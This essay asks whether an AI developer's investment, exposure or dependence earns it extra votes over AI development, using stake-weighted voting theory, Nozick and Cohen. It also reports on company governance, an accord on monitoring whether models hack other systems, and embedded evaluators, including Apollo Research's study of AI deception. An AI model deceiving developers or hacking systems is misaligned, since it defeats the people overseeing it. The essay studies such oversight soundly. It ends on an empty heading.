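# Whether Investment, Security Exposure or Economic Dependence Earns a Greater Say over AI Development

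## What a stake is and why it might give a say

Companies and governments that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) often claim a greater say over its development than other people, because more of their money, security or prosperity depends on it. Suppose a legislature is weighing a halt to the training of larger systems. A developer objects that it has the most to lose, because it has borrowed heavily to build data centres and a halt would ruin it. A woman who owns no shares in the company and does not use its products answers that the next system might kill her, and that she never agreed to the risk. Both argue from what they could lose, but only the developer chose to take its risk, and it is far from obvious whether that should change how much power either of them gets.

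A stake is how much better or worse a party's interests fare under one option than under another. A company that will go bankrupt whether or not the halt goes through therefore has no stake in it. A say is formal power over the decision, such as a vote, a seat on the body that decides, or a veto. Consulting people at a hearing or compensating them afterwards does not give them a say.

Stakes can be imposed, assumed or self-created. The woman's stake is imposed, because it results from what others do and she did not choose it. An investor who buys shares in the developer has an assumed stake, because he chose to take it on and could have declined. Suppose a government's own AI programme provokes a neighbour into starting a rival one, which the government then fears. Its stake is self-created, because it brought about the source of its own exposure. Assumed and self-created stakes both count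 as chosen stakes.

### From being affected to having power

The simplest case for giving power to people with a stake rests on the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces this view to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, that what touches all must be approved by all. It takes an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire uses an enormous gun in Texas to fire sulphur into the atmosphere and cool the planet. Some countries get a gentler climate and others get worse storms. The Texas government doesn't object, and the federal government doesn't notice. Under the all-affected principle, people in the stormier countries should have a say wherever they vote, because the billionaire's decision affects them.

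Many writers trace the modern version of the all-affected principle to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. He thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also had concerns. He asked whether people who pay more tax should get more of a voice, since tax decisions affect them more, and he noted that a friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that his own people should take part in United States elections. The principle also doesn't settle how large a say each affected person should have. A halt to AI development would affect both the developer and the bystander, so both get a say, but they would disagree about how much. *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (Hayward 2024) starts from a version that gives people an equal role in shaping the norms that significantly affect them. On that version, the developer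 gets the same vote as anyone else.

The developer needs something stronger, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, appear to supply it. They argue that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person has a stake only if the options make a difference to her interests; strong feelings are not enough. The principle supports equal votes where stakes are roughly equal, which they think is reasonable to assume for national elections. It gives some power to everyone with a stake and none to people without one, which is why a town's citizens decide the town's affairs. Where only one person has a stake, as in what she thinks or whether someone may beat her, she decides alone, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey see individual rights as the same principle applied on the smallest scale.

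They give three arguments for the principle. The first is that equal respect requires equal votes only when stakes are about equal, though many theorists leave out this condition. When stakes are unequal, equal votes subject people with a great deal at risk to the will of people the matter barely affects. The second argument is from autonomy. Someone who decides her own affairs governs her own life, and by extension people govern more of their lives when they have more power over whatever affects them more. If everyone had an equal vote on everything, they would all have the same low degree of autonomy. The third argument is mathematical.

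### The theorem

In a choice between two options, x and y, a person's stake is the size of the difference between how well she fares under each, |u(x) − u(y)|. If each voter's weight equals her stake and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority will pick the option with the greater total welfare. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013) quotes this simple form from Fleurbaey and explains why it holds. If x has the greater total, the people who do better under x gain more from it in total than the others lose. Since each person's weight equals the size of her gain or loss, x gets more weighted votes than y.

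Suppose an electorate has one developer with a stake of 10 in continuing and ten bystanders with a stake of 4 each in pausing. If each person's votes equal their stake, the developer casts 10 votes, more than any single bystander, but the bystanders together cast 40. Pausing wins, and total welfare is 30 units higher than it would be under continuing.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which way. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who knew all the stakes could announce the answer and skip the vote. Suppose four of the ten bystanders want to continue because they have an illness that they hope faster AI progress will cure. Then continuing gets 10 + 16 = 26 votes and pausing gets 24.

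One person, one vote would also have chosen a pause in the original example, by ten to one. The two rules give different results when a small group has very large stakes. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, imagine a city voting on whether to allow taller buildings. A tenth of the residents are renters who might lose their homes, and each gains 100 from a yes; the rest are homeowners who each gain 1 from a no. The proposal loses by nine to one, although it would have produced more than ten times as much welfare as its rejection. It would pass if votes were weighted by stakes, and the weights need not be exact. Flanigan and colleagues prove that if estimates of stakes are off by up to some factor, the worst-case loss grows by no more than that factor.

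The renters are sympathetic, but the same mathematics applies to anyone with a large stake. If the developer's stake were 50 instead of 10, the developer would outvote all ten bystanders, and by the theorem that would be the better result.

Berndt Rasmussen notes that the theorem requires everyone with a stake to vote, which young children and people not yet born cannot do. The theorem also ranks only the options on the ballot. If a small, influential group persuades everybody that a third option is not feasible, the better of the remaining two may still be a poor choice. For example, a ballot that offers only a full halt or full speed ahead leaves out a slower pace that might beat both. But adding the slower pace makes three options, and the results of Flanigan and colleagues imply that no non-random rule based on stake-weighted rankings can then guarantee more than a third of the best achievable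 welfare.

### What goes into the numbers

The result then depends on how the 10 and the 4 are measured. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing rather than in narrow financial terms, and they leave it to a theory of justice to compare one person's flourishing with another's. Their own version of the theorem can also give priority to the worse off. To do this, it transforms everyone's welfare with a function that rises more slowly at higher levels, and only then takes differences. If the function is a square root, a well-off person who falls from 100 to 81 has the same stake as a badly off person who falls from 16 to 9, because the roots drop from 10 to 9 and from 4 to 3, even though the first person lost 19 units and the second only 7.

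So a rich party that reports its losses in dollars has not yet shown how large its stake is. Companies face a further difficulty because the principle applies to the stakes of individuals. A company's stake therefore has to consist of what its owners, staff and customers would lose, and some of them would find other investments, jobs and products.

Yet Brighouse and Fleurbaey also cite shareholder voting, where votes follow the number of shares, as a common application of proportionality. This is hard to square with measuring stakes by flourishing, since a pensioner's hundred shares may matter more to her than a thousand do to a billionaire. The example holds roughly among the shareholders of a single company, where those with more shares usually gain or lose more from its decisions. But it leaves out employees and neighbours, who may have a lot at stake and own no shares, and the paper later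 names the capitalist firm among the associations that fall short on democracy. A developer therefore cannot cite its shareholdings to justify a larger vote on what happens to everybody else.

### Whether it matters how the stake arose

Their paper does not settle whether the origin of a stake matters, though two passages lean towards ignoring it. People convicted of crimes, they argue, should usually keep the vote, because they keep their stakes in political decisions even if they forfeit some other rights. They also argue that joining a firm or a religious group voluntarily does not justify undemocratic rule within it, partly because poverty or social pressure so often drives the choice. The word "assumed" therefore needs care, since a worker with no other offer has not chosen his stake in the way an investor has. Both passages protect people from losing an ordinary say, but neither gives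 anyone grounds to claim an extra one by raising their own stake. The proportionality principle is compatible with a theory of justice that discounts chosen stakes because people should bear the consequences of their own gambles, and also with one that counts those stakes in full.

This is a serious gap, because parties can change their stakes. A developer with a stake of 10 could raise its stake to 50, and its votes with it, by borrowing so much that a pause would ruin it. The theorem would still hold, because it concerns stakes on the day of the vote. But the bystanders, who did nothing, would lose a decision they would otherwise have won, and every other developer would have a reason to borrow too.

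Perhaps some real stakes should not count at all. Berndt Rasmussen adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a woman deciding which of her suitors to marry. In her version there is one suitor, Adam, and the woman must decide whether to marry him. If he has more welfare at stake than she does, voting weighted by stakes lets him outvote her and marry her against her will. Berndt Rasmussen suggests ignoring a person's stake where counting it would threaten someone else's autonomy. Forcing the woman to marry would violate her autonomy, while her refusal would not violate Adam's, so only she gets a vote.

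A bystander could similarly argue that a developer overrides her autonomy if it exposes her to a lethal risk without her consent, whereas refusing the developer permission leaves it poorer but no less free. The strength of the parallel depends on how large a risk must be to count as a violation. Drivers put strangers at some risk every day, and few people think each stranger should have a veto.

### Unequal votes between equals

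Some philosophers reject weighted votes even when the weights match people's stakes exactly. Relational egalitarians hold that equality is about how people relate to one another, and two of the most prominent, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, insist on equal votes. In Kolodny's words, "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." A citizen whose vote counts twice as much as a neighbour's seems to have power over that neighbour, and a society that made all its decisions by such votes would look like a hierarchy.

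Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, replies that when people relate as equals, they do so in some particular respect, so the objection has to name the respect in which weighted votes make them unequal. He considers moral, epistemic, social and empirical standing, and argues that people can remain equals in each when their votes are weighted by their stakes. He adds that unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones by the relational egalitarian's own standard. He defends only weights based on affected interests. His example of a morally problematic weighting is giving white voters extra weight because they are white.

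The reply is easiest to accept when different people have the largest stake in different decisions. A wheelchair user whose vote counts extra on ramps, but not on library hours, doesn't rank above anyone else. The reply is harder to accept when the same party has the largest stake in every decision of a certain kind. A developer with extra votes on every question about AI would start to look like the superior Anderson and Kolodny have in mind, even if its stake were measured correctly each time.

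### When everyone could lose their life

Most decisions impose larger losses on some people than on others, so the proportionality principle gives people unequal votes. Human extinction is an exception because everyone would lose their life, whether they ran the company developing the AI or had never bought a share in it. A risk of extinction therefore exposes everyone to the same chance of the same loss. Since their stakes are equal, the principle gives them equal votes, and on this question it leads to the same conclusion as Kolodny and Anderson.

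That is only a starting point. A child would lose more years than her grandfather, and a dying patient might gain a good deal from faster medical progress. Decisions about AI also involve much besides the danger of extinction, and those other effects do not fall equally on everyone. But differences of age and health have little to do with who builds the systems. A developer can claim an investment at stake in addition to a life, and it would have to show that the investment adds a lot when stakes are measured in flourishing.

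A party with a stake might also claim to speak for others, including future beings. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want the greatest total wellbeing, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. If the theorem's totals included enough future beings, their interests would outweigh those of everyone now alive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that future generations have interests that deserve representation, but they would entrust those interests to the whole electorate. Under that model, nobody gets extra votes for offering to represent future generations.

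Knowledge looks more promising as a basis for the developer's claim. Brighouse and Fleurbaey generally deny that expertise earns formal power, since knowing more does not entitle anyone to represent other people's interests, and they want experts to work by persuading voters. They allow that things may be different where all voters have the same interests and differ only in what they know. A developer could try to claim that exception for the risk of extinction, since hardly anyone wants extinction. But the developer also profits from continuing, and the exception no longer applies once interests diverge. A party that wants more than an equal vote on such a risk therefore needs some other ground. The usual candidates are money invested, exposure to rivals and an economy that depends on the technology, but the party has often helped bring these about.

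## Depending on a borrowed bus: whether chosen dependence gives a say

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) uses the case of a borrowed bus to argue against the view that people have a right to a say in whatever importantly affects them. A man lends his bus to a group of people for a year while he is abroad, and they come to depend on it and arrange their lives around it. When he returns at the end of the year, as he said he would, and asks for the bus back, they answer that his decision will greatly affect their lives, so they should have a say in it. Nozick thinks their claim has no merit.

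The borrowers do have a stake, because they will be worse off without the bus. Their stake comes from reliance, meaning that they arranged their affairs in the expectation of keeping the bus, and they could have chosen not to do so because they had it for only a year. Nozick gives several reasons for denying them a say. The bus belongs to the man, and they came to depend on it because using it made them better off. Keeping it in good repair doesn't entitle them to a say either. If asked at the start, both sides would have agreed that the decision at the end of the year was his alone. Nozick thinks the same about the musicians in an orchestra that made good money only while Arturo Toscanini conducted it. Most of them would have lost a good job if he retired, but they had no right to vote on whether he did. Nozick allows that Toscanini perhaps ought to have considered the musicians, but that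 would not have given them a say.

The man's claim to take back the bus rests mostly on his owning it. Suppose instead that it belonged to the whole village and he merely kept the keys. The borrowers would depend on it just as much, but his return would no longer settle who gets to use it, and the village would have to weigh their need against other uses. The terms of the loan also matter. Suppose the man owns the bus but told the borrowers to keep it for as long as they needed it, and they sold their cars. He would treat them badly if he took it back the next morning, and nobody could claim that they would have agreed to this at the outset.

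Ownership has limits in Nozick's theory too. Killing someone or chopping off his arm importantly affects his life, but these acts are wrong because they violate his rights, whether or not he gets a vote. After setting aside such acts and the decisions that belong to someone by right, Nozick doubts that much remains for people to have a say in.

### The developer as owner and as borrower

An AI developer can compare itself to the owner of the bus. Suppose a hospital has built its record-keeping around one of the developer's models, and the developer wants to retire the model. The hospital says it should have a vote because it depends on the model. Nozick would answer that the model belongs to the developer, that the hospital benefited from it, and that the developer never promised in the contract to keep it available.

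The developer might give the same answer to a bystander who wants to stop its next system, since it owns those chips and that code too. But the bystander is asking not to be killed by the developer's property, whereas the hospital is asking to keep using it. Owning a bus gives someone the right to take it back when a loan ends, but not the right to drive it through a crowd.

The developer can also be in the borrower's position. Suppose the public tolerated the risks of AI development for years because they seemed small, and the developer took on debt and built data centres expecting this to continue. Then the risks grow, the public wants a halt, and the developer objects that a halt would ruin it. The developer has benefited from the public's tolerance and now depends on it, as the borrowers depended on the bus. If dependence gave the borrowers no right to the bus, it gives the developer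 no right to go on endangering people.

This version doesn't fit perfectly either. The bus owner agreed to a loan and said when he would be back, but the public did neither. Many people may not have known there was a risk to tolerate. The developer could also reply that it never borrowed anything, because a small enough risk violates nobody's rights and needs no permission. Whether that is true depends on when exposing people to a risk wrongs them.

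### Nozick on imposing risk

Nozick takes up this question earlier in the same book and admits that it is a serious problem for a theory of natural rights. He can't see a principled way to set a threshold of expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size) above which an action violates someone's rights. The natural-rights tradition treats even the theft of a penny as a violation, so it has no minimum harm from which to derive the threshold.

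Nozick considers three ways to treat a risky act. Society can ban it, permit it if the person who does it compensates those he actually harms, or permit it if he compensates everyone he exposes to the risk. Paying only the victims is hard when the harm is death, since the dead cannot collect. Nozick suggests that people could, while alive, sell the right to their own death payment to a company. This scheme would fail if the risk were human extinction, because neither the company nor anyone who owed it money would survive. The remaining choices are to ban the act or to pay everyone in advance, and Nozick thinks that working out and making those payments would be enormously cumbersome.

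Nozick also discusses a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thinks people would agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life. Each driver, for example, accepts danger from the others in return for being allowed to drive. Nozick replies that this is still unfair to some people, such as children who die before they have imposed any risks. The trade looks worse for a bystander to AI development, who will never expose the developer to a comparable risk.

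Nozick sometimes allows people to act first and compensate others later, which might give a developer some help. He allows this only when getting consent beforehand is impossible or very expensive, and nobody can negotiate with eight billion people. But he also excludes acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be compensated. A low enough probability of harm might not cause fear, he notes, so the developer would have to argue that the risk is small, not just that consent is impractical.

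The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out a tension between Nozick's chapter on risk, where a right is often only a claim to compensation, and his later chapters, where the owner's choice is decisive, whatever anyone offers to pay. The verdict on the bus fits the later chapters. If payment were always enough, the borrowers could keep the bus by paying the owner what it was worth to him. Even the chapter on risk would help them little, because he is standing in front of them and they can ask for his consent.

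Nozick argues that whether people owe compensation for banning a dangerous activity depends on how badly the ban disadvantages the person who wanted to do it. He imagines a manufacturer who wants to use an efficient process that is very risky for people living near his factory. They may stop him without compensating him for lost profits, because he has lost only his most profitable option. He might deserve compensation only if the process were his sole way of earning a living, which Nozick calls an extravagant supposition. But when someone with epilepsy is forbidden to drive, those who gain safety from the ban should compensate him, because almost everyone drives and being unable to is a serious disadvantage.

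A developer with other products to sell is in the manufacturer's position. One that has borrowed so heavily that a ban would bankrupt it looks more like the man with only one possible living, but it put itself in that position, and Nozick does not say whether that matters. He is less generous to a neighbour who plans an ugly building solely so that people will pay him not to build it. The neighbour may charge only for what he gives up by not building, excluding the payment he hoped for. A developer that enlarged a project in order to be bought off would deserve the same treatment. Even where Nozick favours the person under the ban, he grants them compensation rather than a vote.

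### A rule that ignores where stakes come from

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a strict version of the proportionality principle, on which only a person's stake in a decision may affect the weight of her vote. Like Brighouse and Fleurbaey, they appeal to autonomy. Suppose three people vote on three proposals. Each person wants a different proposal, which matters immensely to her and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted by interests, so that everyone gets what matters most to them.

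Angell and Huseby do not say whether the all-affected principle applies to private dealings, and they hold that some individual rights lie outside democratic decision-making, so they could agree with Nozick about the bus. But a halt to AI development would be a public decision, and under their criterion a stake in such a decision counts in full even if someone chose it. If a developer's owners and staff would suffer badly from a halt, they get votes in proportion to that harm, even if the company's reckless borrowing put them in that position.

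They exclude other considerations because they think people disagree about justice and should settle the matter together. They object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's use of a theory of social justice to measure stakes because letting one theory set the weights would settle that disagreement before anyone votes. A discount for chosen stakes faces the same objection, since people also disagree about how far anyone is responsible for his own situation, and someone would have to decide that before the vote.

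Angell and Huseby see that investment could be a problem, because it would be implausible for the rich to gain more voting power than the poor through their investments and property. They reply that many people without property also have strong interests, for instance in housing or the environment, and that a sum of money may matter less to a billionaire than a site matters to the poor people whose traditional life depends on it. They also think that autonomy matters more for those who have little of it. These points limit how large a rich person's stake is likely to be, but they don't stop him from making it larger. The moral filter they assume would exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, but not the interest of a developer who wants to make money and would be glad to do so without hurting anyone.

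In a note, Angell and Huseby respond to the political theorists Goodin and Tanasoca, who compare having many interests to having expensive tastes for voting power. They answer that if you have a say in one more decision than I do, I lose nothing as long as that decision doesn't affect me. That seems right, but the developer and the bystanders are voting on the same decision, so when the developer in the earlier example raises its stake from 10 to 50, each bystander's share of the votes falls from 8% to about 4.4%.

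### Expensive tastes

The comparison comes from a debate about what people should have equal amounts of. If people should have equal welfare, then someone who is miserable without fine wine should get more money than someone who is content with beer. In Ronald Dworkin's example, Louis deliberately trained himself to want ancient claret and plovers' eggs and now needs them to be as happy as other people, but almost nobody thinks other people should pay for them.

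Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees with Dworkin about Louis but for a different reason. Dworkin thinks people should have equal resources, so he would refuse to pay for expensive tastes, however people acquired them. Cohen objects only to paying for tastes that people chose to develop. He doesn't blame Louis, who may have had good reasons, but he thinks it is "nobody else's business to pick up the tab". He says the same about a gambler who freely risked his welfare in the hope of gaining more and lost. A developer that borrowed to build data centres and now faces a halt is in a similar position.

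Cohen is writing about who should pay, though, and getting from money to votes takes a further step. The argument would be that extra votes for a chosen stake also burden other people, because their own votes then count for less. This supports discounting the chosen part of the developer's stake, but not taking away the ordinary vote that its owners and staff have because they, too, could die. The discount also applies to critics, such as a man who buys a cheap house beside a data centre and then wants extra votes because of the noise. It doesn't apply to the risk of human extinction, because nobody chose to be exposed to it.

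Cohen reports Thomas Scanlon's view that expensive tastes have no claim on others because they are peripheral or idiosyncratic, and that whether people chose them is only superficially important. On that view, a developer's profits might still count for less than a bystander's life, but because of the kind of interest each is. An investor who inherited his shares would therefore have no stronger claim than one who bought them.

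### When reliance deserves protection

If choice matters, a person's claim is stronger the less choice he had. Cohen would refuse to help Louis but would help Paul, who loves photography, can't afford it, and could never have learned to like fishing, which is cheap. Cohen asks whether someone could have avoided a disadvantage or could get rid of it now. If he could not have avoided it but can now overcome it, others should usually pay for him to overcome it, not to stay as he is. A town that grew up around a data centre because there was no other work could claim help to find another living on these grounds, which is different from asking for the data centre to run for ever.

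A company that falls behind can still sell other things or return the money to its investors. A developer therefore had alternatives to borrowing, even if it says a rival would otherwise have overtaken it. Like Nozick's manufacturer, it would have lost its best option but kept several decent ones.

People can also choose something without being able to foresee what it will cost them. Cohen gives the example of someone whose taste in music turns out to be expensive to satisfy. That person can take responsibility for liking the music and still reasonably regard its price as bad luck. An investor who funded a harmless-looking product, years before anybody suspected a danger, could similarly call a halt bad luck. This excuse gets weaker with every warning, and a developer that issued the warnings itself can hardly use it.

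Sometimes people rely on something because others invited them to. A bus owner who told people to keep the bus as long as they liked owes them at least time to find other transport. Likewise, a government that urges a developer to build and promises permits for ten years should not withdraw them after two without notice or compensation. But a woman in another country, who promised nothing and may not have heard of the project, doesn't owe the developer a larger vote over whether she lives. An invitation therefore supports a claim against whoever gave it, usually to notice or money.

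### Paying 40 to win a vote

Another reason to discount chosen stakes is practical and does not depend on blaming anyone. Suppose a developer can spend 40 on equipment that has no other use. If it is then allowed to continue, it will earn 50 and each of ten bystanders will lose 4. The possible results are as follows.

| | Developer | Ten bystanders together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer never invests | 0 | 0 | 0 |
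| It invests and then has to stop | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| It invests and continues | +10 | −40 | −30 |

If the vote takes place before the developer spends any money, its stake is the 10 it would make in profit. The bystanders have a combined stake of 40, so they win. If the vote takes place afterwards, the developer has already spent 40 that it can't recover. Its stake is now the 50 it would earn by continuing, so it wins by 50 to 40. A developer that expects a late vote will invest because it will gain 10, although everyone together will end up 30 worse off than if it had done nothing.

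The late vote picks the better of the two remaining options, since −30 beats −40, but the developer has already removed the best option, which was never to invest. More generally, when the investment costs 40 and the bystanders would lose 40, a project is worth starting only if it earns more than 80, but a late vote approves any project that earns more than 40. Projects that earn between 40 and 80 therefore win the vote even though they reduce welfare.

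The outcome also depends on the equipment having no other use. If the developer could resell it for 30, stopping would leave it with 30 instead of nothing, so its stake in continuing would be only 20 and it would lose the late vote. A developer that wants to win therefore has a reason to avoid equipment it could resell, and to make itself as hard to rescue as possible.

One remedy is to count the developer's stake as it stood before it invested. The developer then has 10 votes whenever the vote takes place, so it can expect to lose and has no reason to spend the 40. Worthwhile projects still pass. If the equipment would earn 100, the developer's stake before investing is 60, enough to beat the 40 votes against it. But the rule works only if developers believe it will be enforced. If the developer invests anyway, enforcing the rule at that point makes everyone together worse off by 10, so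 a legislature will be tempted to make an exception. The rule therefore needs to be in place before the money is spent, and it is much less fair to a developer that had no warning of it.

Economists have studied a similar problem with land. Governments can take private land for public projects such as roads, and they usually pay the owner. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) found that if the decision to take the land doesn't depend on how the owner uses it, paying nothing is efficient and paying in full is not. Suppose an owner can spend 60 on a building worth 100, and there is an even chance that the government will take the land and knock the building down. The building yields 50 on average, so it isn't worth putting up. But the owner will build it anyway if the government would pay the full 100, because the owner then gets 100 whether or not the land is taken.

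Blume and colleagues found that neither full compensation nor zero compensation is generally efficient when owners can influence the decision by what they build, as the developer does in the two-stage example. An owner might build partly to make his land too expensive to take. Extra votes could do more damage than compensation, because a compensated owner still gives up the land for the road, while a developer with enough votes carries on and the bystanders bear the harm.

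The result can be disputed. In Miceli's (2007) model in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, landowners invest the same, efficient amount whatever the compensation rule. But those landowners also authorise how much land the government acquires. In the AI case, the developer invests and different parties, the bystanders, want to be able to stop it, so it is doubtful that his result carries over.

Blume and colleagues also describe a case that favours the investor. A government that considers only its own budget may take land too readily if the land is free, so compensation may be needed to correct its incentives. Likewise, a public that could halt AI projects without paying might halt some that were worth having. Paying the developer a sum that didn't grow with its investment would make the public bear some of the cost of a halt without rewarding the developer for building more.

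## AI companies: the claim from investment and position at the frontier

An AI company can argue that it deserves a greater say over AI development because a halt would cost it money, because it understands the technology better than anyone else, or because it must stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops. Companies often don't separate these arguments, but only the first is about what they stand to lose.

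OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do), because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic gives a similar reason in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

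The argument from knowledge is implicit in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it knows things about its systems that outsiders don't. As for money, OpenAI originally let a nonprofit control the business and capped investors' profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that OpenAI later justified a more conventional for-profit structure by arguing that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of AGI.

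### Who bears the financial risk

Investors in AI companies could lose a great deal. *A Risk Based Model of Stakeholder Theory* (1994), by the business scholar Max Clarkson, distinguishes voluntary from involuntary stakeholders. Voluntary stakeholders, such as investors, bear risk because they have put money, work or something else of value into a firm in the hope of a return. Involuntary stakeholders are people put at risk by the firm's activities, such as bystanders. A company that claims a say because it bears risk therefore has to grant that bystanders bear risk too.

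Investors have also already been compensated for their risk. OpenAI advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and under its earlier structure Microsoft and others agreed to cap their profits at up to a hundred times what they put in. They accepted that they might lose everything in return for a chance of multiplying their money by a hundred, and bystanders were offered no such terms.

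Staff and suppliers are also voluntary stakeholders, and they can have more power than ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift* calls them "superstakeholders" when they own part of a company and supply something it can't do without. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, assured them of jobs. The employees had a lot of money at stake. During the crisis, outside investors considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero, but a share sale that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The board took Altman back within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. *Amoral Drift* describes its explanation of these events as partly speculative, and some employees may simply have thought that Altman was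 the better leader.

Neither the employees nor Microsoft needed extra votes to prevail. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the option of leaving a group as a form of power, and observe that a threat to leave can make others take a member's views more seriously. A bystander can't make that threat, because she supplies nothing the company would miss and can't move out of reach of a system that might kill everyone.

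Company law does require some boards to consider her interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. But those people can't sue if the directors neglect them. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity, and gave it the power to elect three of the company's five directors. Anthropic's board appointed the first trustees, and trustees elect their own successors, so the public has no vote. The company's lawyers say that the company and large groups of its stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift* doubts that stockholders would ever sue trustees for permitting something unsafe but profitable.

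The chapter also considers ways to make superstakeholders less eager for profit. A company could give staff more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. But such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers might take much longer to appear. A company could instead pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few investors want such bonds. Either scheme would reduce the financial stake in pressing ahead without giving any power to the people at risk.

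### Why knowledge is a separate claim

A company's knowledge is a better reason to give it a say than its losses are, since nobody wants ignorant people to run a dangerous technology. But someone can have knowledge without having a stake in the outcome. A retired engineer with a month to live might understand a system better than anyone and have almost nothing to gain or lose from a halt next year.

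Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat competence separately and leave experts to persuade voters, because an expert may know whether a chosen means will achieve a goal without understanding other people's interests or wanting to advance them. They regard influence from threats, bribes, manipulation or fame as illegitimate, and in principle they would count it as part of a party's share of power.

By that standard, an AI company may persuade the public that a proposed safety test is useless by explaining why, but it may not get its way by threatening to move its data centres abroad. Secrecy makes even honest persuasion difficult, because the public can't examine the company's reasons. Anthropic's remedy is to show the evidence to independent evaluators and let them publish conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares this to banking,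 where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. In this comparison, superior knowledge is a reason for supervision. But bank examiners work for a public authority, and Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect.

### How much say the companies have

In practice, companies decide most questions about frontier AI, and they also help to write the rules. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other major companies met United States officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the result. It was hard for people who couldn't read the rules to object to them.

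The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control in the one-page text. Each company undertakes to:

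1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. have an independent committee of its own board oversee the rest.

None of this is legally enforceable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. That Microsoft and Amazon did not sign matters particularly here, because Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI and Amazon has put large sums into Anthropic.

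The signatories accepted duties but still make the decisions themselves. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes their belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. If that happens, the companies will have drafted the rules that bind them. The accord gives people outside the industry no seat on any of the bodies it describes.

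Independent evaluators are the nearest thing to an outside presence. Amodei pledged in September to let them work inside Anthropic, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. In October, Anthropic admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Clubic reports that they have desks at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk staff, except to a few categories of information such as customer data and model design. METR may publish its findings about risks and incidents. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories but cannot veto publication, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

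OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. If an employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, unless the company has approved that employee in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator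 Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman pledged.

Financial ties to AI companies complicate evaluators' independence. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. But even an independent evaluator would not have a say over AI development. METR can publish a warning about a model, but none of the reported terms lets it stop a training run, and the people at risk did not choose METR to act for them.

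### Pausing without a lead

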